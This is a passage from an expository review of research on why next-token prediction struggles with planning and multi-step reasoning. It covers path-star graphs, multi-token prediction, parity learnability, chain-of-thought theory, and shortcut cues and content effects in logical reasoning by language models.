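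Two further tests showed that the failures came from one bad choice at the beginning, not from errors adding up. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5 per cent of the time on the five-arm graphs, even if it led away from the goal. When a small transformer received the correct first node, it completed paths of length 40 with very few errors.

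In the reversed condition, the models had to write 28, 73, 19, 81, 7. Each node can then simply be looked up from the one before, and all three models learned the task. This rules out the explanation that the architectures can't follow the arrows. It also suggests why a chain of thought would help, since a model that first wrote the path backwards could then write it out in the right order.

In the last condition, the researchers replaced the revealed path with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned to do this, getting the nodes near the goal right first and the early ones later, as one would expect from a model that works backwards. But this training is much harder. Of the two models trained from scratch, only the small transformer could fit the training data, and only on the easiest graph. GPT-2 Large failed on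 graphs with 20 arms or with paths of 20 nodes.

### The missing easy cases

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes that next-token prediction itself causes this failure. In the original task, the goal is always at the end of an arm and all the arms are equally long, so the model never trains on easier versions in which the goal is only one or two steps from the start.

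Frydenlund trained small transformers in the ordinary way but let the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last one. If the goal is 81, the first node is the goal itself. Finding the first node takes one look-up if the goal is 19 and two if it is 73. This change made small graphs learnable, and so did mixing arms of different lengths. Copying from the revealed path was still possible in both cases, so it can't be the whole reason for the original failure.

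In another variant, the model first had to list which first node belonged to which goal. This worked in only 4 of 80 runs. The failed models could often name a first node correctly but not trace its arm to the end, even though tracing an arm involves no choice. Frydenlund concludes that the difficult part is reconstructing the arm rather than planning.

That is partly a dispute about words, since a model can plan in this task only by tracing connections. Both accounts imply that the model learns too little from a single all-or-nothing node. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this when they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it was right 18.9 per cent of the time on five-arm graphs. The accounts differ over what to expect outside this task. If the cause is a lack of easier cases, the failure should be rarer in ordinary text, which contains problems of many sizes. However,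 Frydenlund's methods all stopped working as the graphs grew, and the largest sizes in the experiments were only five arms and 15 nodes per arm. Their success also depended on details such as generating new graphs throughout training. With settings close to the original ones, naming a random node worked in 3 of 20 runs.

The first node is easier to learn when the model has memorised the graph than when the graph is in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise the arrows of one path-star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. For 75 per cent of the paths, they also trained the models to give only the first node. When given goals on the remaining paths, the models chose the right first node with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

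The explanation is that nodes on the same arm had acquired similar embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens), even though most of those nodes had never appeared together in an example. The model could therefore compare the goal with each neighbour of the start and choose the most similar, which takes one step instead of up to ten. This shows that next-token prediction can organise facts in a way that makes inference easier. It probably helps less with a new problem, because the premises first appear in the prompt and training could not have organised them.

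### Putting the goal into the text

If finished solutions don't show the plan, one remedy is to add it to the training text. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of a text to an earlier place, between two special markers. For example, the path "7, 81, 19, 73, 28" might become "7, [19, 73], 81, 19, 73, 28". The model then has to predict a later part of the route before it predicts the node after 7. The loss is still ordinary cross-entropy, except that it leaves out the opening marker, and half the training examples stay unchanged.

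They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, on 200,000 examples of each graph. After standard training, it again did no better than chance. After training on the altered data, it solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms perfectly when the paths had five nodes, even without writing a subgoal first. On two-arm graphs with ten-node paths, its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent when it answered directly, but rose to 91 per cent when it first wrote its own subgoal.

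The gains were smaller on a task with many decisions. The models had to execute an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27 per cent with standard training to 48 per cent with the altered data, and to 51 per cent when the model also wrote a goal first.

GPT-4, used as a judge of stories, chose the new model's 77 per cent of the time when that model received an explicit goal and the standard model received a few examples in its prompt. Without a goal, the figure was only 40 per cent. The altered training therefore made it easier to steer a story towards a given ending, but there is no sign that it made the model better at planning stories on its own.

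### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy changes the objective. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next k tokens from the same preceding text, usually through k separate output layers called heads. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, average the losses of the heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_k}{k}$$

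Here L₁ is the cross-entropy loss for the next token, L₂ is the loss for the token after that, and so on. When k = 1, this is next-token prediction. In the experiments, the trained model generates text one token at a time, using only the first head.

In the five-arm example, a model with k = 3 has to predict 81, 19 and 73 when it has only reached 7. It can't get 19 by looking up the arrow from 81, because 81 hasn't been revealed. But it can work back from the goal, which takes one look-up for 73, two for 19 and three for 81. The additional predictions, 73 and 19, therefore provide the easier cases that Frydenlund found missing.

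Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with 25 million weights on a million five-arm graphs. With next-token prediction, it reached 97 per cent accuracy on the training graphs but only 20 per cent on new ones. With three-token prediction, it reached 100 per cent on both. When choosing the first node, the model trained on next-token prediction attended mainly to the start, while the one trained on three-token prediction attended mainly to the goal.

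They also tested whether multi-token prediction helped only by blocking the copying, using trees that branch at every node along the path, so that the revealed path never determines the next step. On these trees, next-token prediction improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

On two other puzzles, predicting more tokens raised accuracy by very different amounts. In Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy was 60.3 per cent with next-token prediction and 64.9 per cent when the model predicted seven tokens. In 3-SAT, where it has to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent to 28.2 per cent with two tokens and 87.5 per cent with seven. The 3-SAT problems were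 small, with 45 conditions and seven variables, which allow only 128 combinations of values.

### What is proved

Huang and colleagues also prove how such planning can arise in a much simpler case. The graph has two arms with one node between the start and each end. The transformer has two layers, which contain only attention. Attention lets each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. The prompt lists the arrows, then the goal, then the start.

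With certain weights, the model solves this task by working backwards. In the first layer, every position reads the token just before it. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start, so the last position reads the goal. The second layer then finds the goal in the list of arrows and retrieves the token that the first layer read there, which is the node that precedes the goal. This is the middle node the model has to write.

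Both objectives could in principle lead to these weights, but they give the first layer different gradients. With two-token prediction, the second head has to predict the goal directly from the first layer's output in this model. The goal is always just before the last position, so the gradient trains the first layer to read the preceding token. Then the second layer only has to learn to match the goal with its copy in the list.

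With next-token prediction, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second layer, which averages over all positions at the start of training. The correct answer is the middle node, which never appears just before the last position. The gradient therefore moves the first layer's attention away from the position where it is needed.

The proof covers a narrow setting in which the two layers are trained one after the other and some weights are held fixed. For next-token prediction, it analyzes only the starting weights, so it shows that training initially moves the weights in the wrong direction, but does not rule out a later correction. Still, it identifies a cause other than the copying of revealed nodes.

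### New shortcuts and conflicting results

Multi-token prediction doesn't always work, even on path-star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models with four heads failed on the same five-arm graph shape that Huang and colleagues' model solved with three. The two experiments used different models and ranges of node labels, so the number of heads alone does not decide the outcome. The method that did succeed in the 2025 paper trains the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, rather than predict each one exactly.

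Training a model to predict additional tokens can also make it worse at predicting the next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a considerable decline with three such methods. The paper's own method instead trains a model to predict its next internal state, and models trained this way solved close to 100 per cent of the path-star problems for every graph shape tested.

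Multi-token prediction can also teach a model steps that are not in its training data, a problem that matters more for valid reasoning. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very simple model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. With next-token prediction, the model learned only the steps in the data. With two-token prediction, it also strengthened the step from A to D, which is not in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so the training signal from E made them partly interchangeable.

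If the letters were statements in an argument, the model would have become more inclined to infer D from A merely because D also leads to the right conclusion. Zhong and colleagues call such transitions structural hallucinations and reduce them with an additional loss that compares the model's predicted internal states with the states it reaches later in the text. The ordinary multi-token loss scores only the predicted tokens, so the model can predict the right destination while representing an impossible route to it.

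### From artificial graphs to large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models and say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They conjecture that it affects stories, because a writer has to plan a plot twist before laying the groundwork for it. Their closest experiment to an everyday task was adding three-digit numbers. The first digit of a sum can depend on carries from all the digits after it, so writing the sum from left to right requires some looking ahead. Standard training did not fail completely on this task, but the small transformer learned faster when the researchers reversed the digits of the sum or hid the earlier correct digits that standard training reveals.

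Pretraining on varied text seems to help to a limited extent. Thankaraj and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B, which has three times as many weights as their main model, learned two-arm and five-arm graphs with five-node paths through standard fine-tuning. GPT-2 Large had scored 19.4 per cent on the five-arm graphs. But Llama still scored at chance on graphs with 20 arms and on two-arm graphs with ten-node paths. Training on the altered data raised its score to 100 per cent on both. A larger pretrained model may therefore need less help with planning, but the same weakness reappears on harder problems.

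Leading developers no longer rely on next-token prediction alone. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose training includes multi-token prediction. Developers use it partly to make text generation faster, so its use doesn't by itself show that these models plan better.

Current models can write a chain of thought before they answer, which is the most important difference from the graph experiments. In the path-star task, the model must choose the right path with the first token of its response. If it can first write "28 comes from 73, 73 from 19, 19 from 81", each step is an easy look-up, which next-token prediction teaches well. The model still has to learn to write out the search, either from the few texts that include one or from rewards for correct answers, an approach explored in later graph experiments.

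## When can gradient descent learn reasoning that takes many steps?

Written steps help with many problems besides path-star graphs, for two reasons. They let a transformer compute more (expressivity), and they make it easier for gradient descent to find the right weights (learnability). A transformer with the right weights can solve some tasks easily even though it is almost impossible for gradient descent to find those weights.

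### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input contains ten tokens or ten thousand, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. If the model has to answer immediately, the number of operations it can perform in sequence doesn't grow with the length of the question.

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and thresholds, such as whether most of the inputs are 1. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier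 proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing out intermediate steps. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) notes that these proofs assume the model records its numbers with limited precision. TC⁰ still includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers.

Some sequential problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is finding the final order of five cards in a row after a list of instructions for rearranging them. The instructions can be followed one by one, but it is faster to merge neighbouring pairs into single instructions, then merge the results, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 for about a million. NC¹ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows logarithmically like this and whose gates have a bounded number of inputs. In 1986 Barrington proved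 that even deciding whether the cards end up where they began is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of fixed depth can answer this question in a single pass for lists of every length, though a deep one could handle all lists up to some length.

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but this remains a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes recent proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of another conjecture in the field, VP ≠ VNP, which dates from the 1970s and concerns circuits that add and multiply. These proofs do not settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

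A chain of thought lifts the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cards after each instruction, the next step needs only that order and one more instruction. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the number of consecutive operations grows with the length of the chain. Huang, Wen and colleagues review results showing that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for the card problem. With polynomially many steps, a model with two layers can solve any problem that polynomial-size circuits can.

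Very short chains don't help, because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain at once and pick the one in which every step is right. For example, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten binary tokens. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a model stays within TC⁰ if the length of its chain grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

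### Why parity gives gradient descent nothing to follow

The results so far concern only what a transformer can express. Parity is the standard example of a task that a transformer can express but hardly learn. The learner receives strings of bits, each labeled with whether the bits at a fixed set of positions have an odd sum, but isn't told the positions. Parity is in TC⁰, because once the positions are known, finding the answer only requires counting the 1s there and checking whether the count is odd. So a transformer can express the solution without writing any intermediate steps.

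Suppose there are four bits, A, B, C and D, and the secret positions are A, B and D. A model that has found two of the three might answer according to whether A + B is odd:

| A | B | D | Correct answer | Answer from A + B | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | even | even | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | odd | even | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | odd | odd | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | even | odd | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | odd | odd | yes |
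| 1 | 0 | 1 | even | odd | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | even | even | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd | even | no |

The guess is right only when D is 0, which is exactly half the time. Adding C by mistake is just as bad, because A + B + C + D is right only when C is 0. Of the 16 possible subsets, one is always right and the other 15 are each right half the time.

The same thing appears in the gradient. Write even as 1 and odd as −1, let h be the correct parity and f_θ the model's output, and take the squared-error loss ½𝔼[(h − f_θ)²]. Its gradient is

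$$\nabla_\theta L_h = \mathbb{E}[f_\theta \nabla f_\theta] - \mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla f_\theta]$$

The first term is the same for every secret subset. Only the second depends on h, and it measures how well h correlates with the changes in output that the weights can produce. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so no single pattern of change can correlate strongly with many of them. If there are N possible subsets, the variance of the gradient across them satisfies

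$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{F(\theta)^2}{N}, \qquad F(\theta)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_\theta\|^2$$

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on this bound, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. With 32 secret positions among 64 bits, N is about 1.8 billion billion. The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is then typically less than a billionth of F, so small errors in the gradient can obscure it.

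Kim and Suzuki prove a version for finite training sets. They assume that the number of secret positions grows in proportion to the number of bits, that the model's gradients grow only polynomially, and that the gradients contain small, possibly worst-case errors. With exponentially many examples and exponentially small errors, no polynomial number of gradient queries is enough. The final loss stays close to that of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between odd and even. With polynomially many examples, the theorem rules out success only within a certain polynomial number of queries.

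The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Each one is a linear equation about which positions belong to it, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations, solves them with about as many examples as there are bits. This method combines individual examples with one another, but the model in the theorem receives only a gradient averaged over them.

### Splitting parity into two-bit steps

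Now suppose the training text includes an intermediate result, P, which records whether A + B is odd. The answer is then whether P + D is odd. A model that uses only A or only B still predicts P no better than chance. But each step combines only two bits, and 64 bits form 2,016 pairs, so the same bound now allows a signal of up to about one forty-fifth of F instead of a billionth of F.

In Kim and Suzuki's proof, the gradient signal comes from the correlation between P and the product of A and B. With bits coded as 1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. At the start of training, the model's attention layer averages all the bits, and its feed-forward layer roughly squares the average, which gives the product of every pair. The product of A and B equals P in every example, while the other products match P only half the time, so their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel over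 many examples. The remaining gradient increases the attention to A and B.

For 32 secret positions, the full chain has 31 steps, which combine pairs of bits, then pairs of results, until one answer remains. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples of d bits, one large gradient update brings the error on new strings close to zero for any secret subset. With teacher forcing, no step in this task requires a search through all the subsets, whereas on path-star graphs teacher forcing made every step easy except the first.

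They also prove a result without teacher forcing. The loss still includes the correct intermediate results, but the model computes each step from its own earlier results, so errors in early steps would spoil the training of later ones. To prevent this, the model tests its early steps on additional random strings and sets later steps to zero until the early ones produce informative results. Training takes one update for each level of the chain, which is five updates for 32 positions.

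Both theorems describe a simplified one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position. More importantly, the feed-forward layer contains a fixed function that computes the parity of two bits, so the model only has to learn which bits to combine.

In experiments with 64 bits, 32 secret positions and 100,000 examples, a model trained only on final answers never did better than chance. It applied its layer to its own output 31 times, so it could have represented all the intermediate results, but it had no training signal for them. Training on the intermediate results without teacher forcing or checks reduced the loss on them but left the final answers at chance. Adding either teacher forcing or checks was enough to solve the task.

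### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues describe the same obstacle in chains of implications. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the whole input, reveal useful information about the answer. Information is useful if its amount shrinks no faster than polynomially as the input gets longer. The parity of k bits has globality k as long as k is at most half the total, because any k − 1 of the bits are independent of the answer.

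Their main example asks whether one statement follows from another through a list of links. Take six statements joined by six arrows, which form either one ring of six or two rings of three. The two statements in question are either on opposite sides of the single ring or in different rings. Two arrows can't distinguish these cases, since both contain six pairs of consecutive arrows and nine pairs of separate ones, but three arrows can, because they may close a ring. In general, n − 1 arrows can't distinguish one ring of 2n from two rings of n.

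The amount of training that transformers needed for this task grew roughly exponentially with n. At n = 7, a problem has only 14 statements, but a model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more in 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples (over 51 million examples in total).

An easier version of the task offers partial clues. With 24 arrows placed at random among 24 statements, a transformer reached more than 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 updates. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it relied on how many arrows touched the two statements in question. Well-connected statements are more likely to have a path between them, but the number of arrows is a poor guide to whether the conclusion follows.

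They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do slightly better than chance if and only if the globality stays constant as the problem grows. They prove part of this for one variant of the ring task, which has either one ring of 3n or three rings of n. A polynomial-size transformer trained by gradient descent from random weights fails to learn this variant, provided that the learning rate, gradient size and numerical precision also stay within polynomial limits.

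A chain of thought removes the barrier only if the training data includes suitable intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues call the space for intermediate text a scratchpad. With an agnostic scratchpad, the model can write any text there, and the loss depends only on the answer. They prove that the same variant of the ring task remains unlearnable in this case. With an educated scratchpad, the training data includes the steps, such as a walk along the arrows from the first statement. Each step then has a globality of 3 in the ring task and 2 in parity, and transformers learn both tasks.

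A model that learns to reason in steps may still fail on problems longer than those it trained on. One model trained on walks of six arrows was perfect on new walks of six but failed on walks of twelve. A model trained with an inductive scratchpad, which lets it use only the question and its latest step to write the next one, could handle walks of twelve. With this method, models trained on parity with up to 30 bits worked for up to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. Models trained on 10-digit addition worked for up to 18 digits. Another version of the method went from 4 digits to 26, but it needed random extra tokens in the input.

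### Going beyond the training length

Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach a model reasoning steps that also work on longer problems, including problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. Their prompts link variables by actions, such as "b = +a, c = −b", and give a starting value, such as "a = −1". The model writes the value of each variable in turn.

How far the model generalizes to longer chains depends on the actions. If they are rotations of a dial, only one rotation takes position 2 to position 5. A model trained on chains of one and two such actions stays accurate on chains whose length grows as a power of the vocabulary size. But if the actions are all the possible rearrangements of five values, 24 of the 120 take 2 to 5. About a fifth of the irrelevant actions in the prompt would therefore give the right next value, so the model can reduce its loss without learning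 to attend only to the action that applies. Longer prompts contain more irrelevant actions, and the proof guarantees accuracy only up to twice the training length. Repeatedly training the model on its own solutions to these longer chains doubles the length each time.

The theorem applies to a one-layer transformer without position information, with uniformly random chains and a vocabulary that grows without limit. The transformer's feed-forward and attention layers learn in separate stages, and 23 of the 25 blocks of its attention matrix are fixed at zero. Accuracy means predicting the next value when all earlier values are correct.

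Continuing for longer than the training examples did can also make errors grow. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, study linear regression, where the task is to estimate unknown coefficients from noisy examples. The worked steps are successive estimates by gradient descent. With D coefficients, M training tasks, K steps per task and α examples per coefficient, the model continues correctly beyond K steps if

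$$\frac{M(K-1)}{D} > \max\left(1, \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

With 100 coefficients, 200 examples in each task and five-step solutions, the model needs more than 25 tasks. With only 50 examples in each task, it needs more than 50 tasks. Below the threshold, the error may stay bounded, grow quadratically as uncorrected errors add up, or grow exponentially as each step magnifies earlier errors. When the tasks have few examples, adding worked steps can at first make long chains worse. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large problems, for a model with a single trainable matrix. The analysis also uses the weights with the lowest loss instead of following the training process.

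A model can also learn better steps than the ones it was trained to imitate. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), a transformer first learned to imitate gradient descent on linear regression. When training continued with the true coefficients as the target, its steps came to resemble the Heavy-Ball method, which reaches the answer faster.

### How many examples are enough?

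Visible steps can also reduce the amount of data that any learner needs. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, consider an unknown rule that writes T tokens one after another, of which the last is the answer. The rule comes from a class with finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. If the learner sees the whole chain in each example, the number of examples that suffices for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

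$$m \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where c depends on the class of rules but not on T. A chain of a thousand tokens thus needs no more examples than a chain of ten. If the learner sees only the final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the class.

The main theorem applies to binary tokens and error-free examples. It does not limit the learner's computation, and it does not concern transformers or gradient descent. The choice of learning algorithm can matter a great deal. For example, Gaussian elimination can learn parity from a few examples that show no intermediate steps, while gradient descent fails to learn it from such examples.

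### What gradient descent adds to the conflict

Learning parity from final answers alone is like learning to predict the first node of a path-star graph. In both cases, correct reasoning has the lowest loss, but gradient descent doesn't reach it. Gradient descent can therefore prevent a model from learning to reason correctly even when the training data contains no mistakes. When a partly correct rule does lower the loss, as with the random arrows, gradient descent can learn that rule first, even though valid inference would lower the loss further.

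Gradient descent may be able to reach the same weights if training begins with the steps visible. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer on parity with all the steps shown, then remove them one level at a time so that its layers learn to compute them internally. With 16 secret positions among 30 bits, a four-layer model reached 100 per cent accuracy when answering immediately. Their proof relies on a structure designed for the task, including connections set in advance to match the levels of the parity calculation. Still, the trained model solves parity without writing any steps, which gradient descent could not have learned efficiently from the answers alone.

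Parity with random bits is also an extreme case. If each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, the guess based on A + B is correct in 90 per cent of cases, and gradient descent can build on it. Many real problems probably contain partial clues of this kind. A model can use such a clue to learn the full inference, or it can permanently rely on the clue instead.

Training text can therefore be correct but still hard to learn from if it leaves out too many steps. A published proof, for example, may omit steps that an expert finds obvious. If each written step combines five of the 64 bits instead of two, the number of combinations the model must distinguish rises from 2,016 to 7.6 million. For problems without worked solutions, the model has to find the steps itself. Abbe and colleagues' result on agnostic scratchpads suggests that this can be infeasible when training starts from random weights,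 although reinforcement learning can teach parity to a model that next-token prediction has already prepared.

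## Do trained models apply logical rules or rely on patterns and beliefs?

A model's score on familiar kinds of question may not reveal whether it still relies on a partial clue. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is small by today's standards and learned by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next one. But fine-tuning it to answer yes or no uses the same cross-entropy loss as next-word prediction, applied only to the answer.

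The researchers called their set of problems SimpleLogic. A short one might be:

> Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. If smart and cautious, then sad. If sad, then quiet. If tall, then kind. Is Alice quiet?

A method called forward chaining solves any such problem. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round gives "sad" and the second gives "quiet", so the answer is yes. If the question were whether Alice is kind, the answer would be no, because nothing establishes that she is tall. The adjectives are interchangeable, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

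### Near-perfect scores without the rule

Zhang and colleagues first worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT performs forward chaining, which showed that BERT's architecture can express the algorithm. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer carries out one round of chaining. With these weights, the 12-layer model made no errors on problems of up to ten rounds.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems of up to six rounds, which they generated by two methods. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The label-first method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Either method can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both. These are the percentages of correct answers by the number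 of rounds a problem needs:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Training on a mixture of the two produced nearly perfect scores on both. But when the researchers adjusted the label-first method slightly, so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six rounds fell to 55.2 per cent.

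### A clue that comes from logic itself

One clue BERT could use was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer yes. In the rule-first data, the answer was yes for 49.9 per cent of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. A model could do well on problems with many rules just by estimating how many there are.

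The link between the number of rules and the answer follows from the nature of proof, so it will appear in almost any collection of problems, unlike the usual dataset flaws, such as a careless annotator writing "not" in every false statement. Its strength depends on how the problems were generated, which is why relying on it works on problems from one method and fails on problems from another.

To check whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until this number no longer predicted the answer, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. The original model's accuracy at six rounds was 88.3 per cent on this balanced set, down from 95.5 on the unbalanced set. A model trained on balanced data reached 68.1 per cent on the label-first problems, compared with 57.3 for the original model. So BERT used the number of rules, but most of its failure had other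 causes.

Removing every such clue is impractical. Suppose that a clue makes one answer correct with probability p, where p is more than a half. To end up with as many problems as before, half of them with each answer, one has to generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many and throw most of them away. In the rule-first data, problems with 15 facts have the answer yes about 91 per cent of the time, so k is about 5.5. If the rules also have a certain average length, the figure is 97.5 per cent and k is 20. For problems that have exactly 58 rules as well, it is 99.1 per cent and k is almost 56. Clues can be combined in endless ways, and each combination tends to be more expensive to remove than its parts.

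The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that learning to reason from data is difficult in general, because BERT had to answer yes or no without writing out a proof. A rough count of the rules in a problem can often predict a yes-or-no answer, but it is much less useful for predicting the next line of a proof. For example, knowing that a problem has 80 rules barely helps predict whether the next line should be "Alice is sad" or "Alice is kind".

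### Three steps or fewer

The models in the SimpleLogic experiment failed mostly on long chains of reasoning, at least after rule-first training. *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models could learn problems that take at most three steps. Each premise was either one statement or two joined by "or". For example, "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid" together imply that Alice is judgmental.

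They fine-tuned eight open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, on 100,000 of these problems. On new problems of the same kind, the models answered 94 to 98 per cent of the three-step questions correctly. On similarly simple problems generated by the label-first method, two of the models scored above 97 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B fell to 73 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B to 69 per cent.

The new problems didn't need longer chains than the training problems, so the researchers looked for other differences and found two. Some label-first problems stated the same premise twice. Both of Zhang and colleagues' methods also put all the single statements at the end of the list, whereas in the training data they were scattered among the others.

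Duplicating or moving statements can't change what follows from the premises, but both affected Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best of the fine-tuned models. Its accuracy on the rule-first and label-first problems dropped when the researchers added duplicates, and moving the single statements to the start of the list lowered it by up to 14 percentage points. Further training on problems with duplicates or varied positions restored much of the lost accuracy. However, the model trained on varied positions, though less sensitive to position, was still unreliable and did worse than before on three-step label-first problems.

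These models also answered without writing any steps. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored at least 98 per cent on every set without fine-tuning. But a chain of thought was not enough by itself. Prompting GPT-4o for one raised its score on the three-step label-first problems to only 66 per cent, from 51 per cent when it answered directly.

### When the conclusion is believable

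Made-up exercises about Alice leave no room for beliefs. In ordinary arguments, believability can serve as another clue:

> Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. Therefore, every canine is a mammal.

An argument can have a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Psychologists call the influence of an argument's content on judgements of its logic a content effect. In a classic experiment described by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns in human volunteers and in language models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Beliefs had little influence on accuracy in an easier task, which required only a single inference about which of two things is bigger. They had much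 more influence on accuracy with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises that use words such as "all", "some" and "no".

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". The syllogisms cover all 64 possible combinations of premise types, and half have conclusions that are true in the real world. The models had to say whether each argument was valid, either immediately or after a chain of thought. On the syllogisms reserved for testing, Qwen2.5-32B gave these percentages of correct answers:

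| Argument | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5 | 86.7 |

The researchers define the content effect (CE) as the average advantage that a model gets when belief and logic agree. If A is accuracy, then

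$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}}\big)\Big]$$

For Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers, the unrounded differences are 39.08 and 30.54 percentage points. The content effect is their average, 0.348. It would be 1 if the verdicts depended only on belief. A chain of thought reduced it to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B (a fuller table in the same paper has 0.095 and 0.017). Across all ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with a chain of thought. Even with a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about 13 per cent of the invalid arguments whose conclusions were true.

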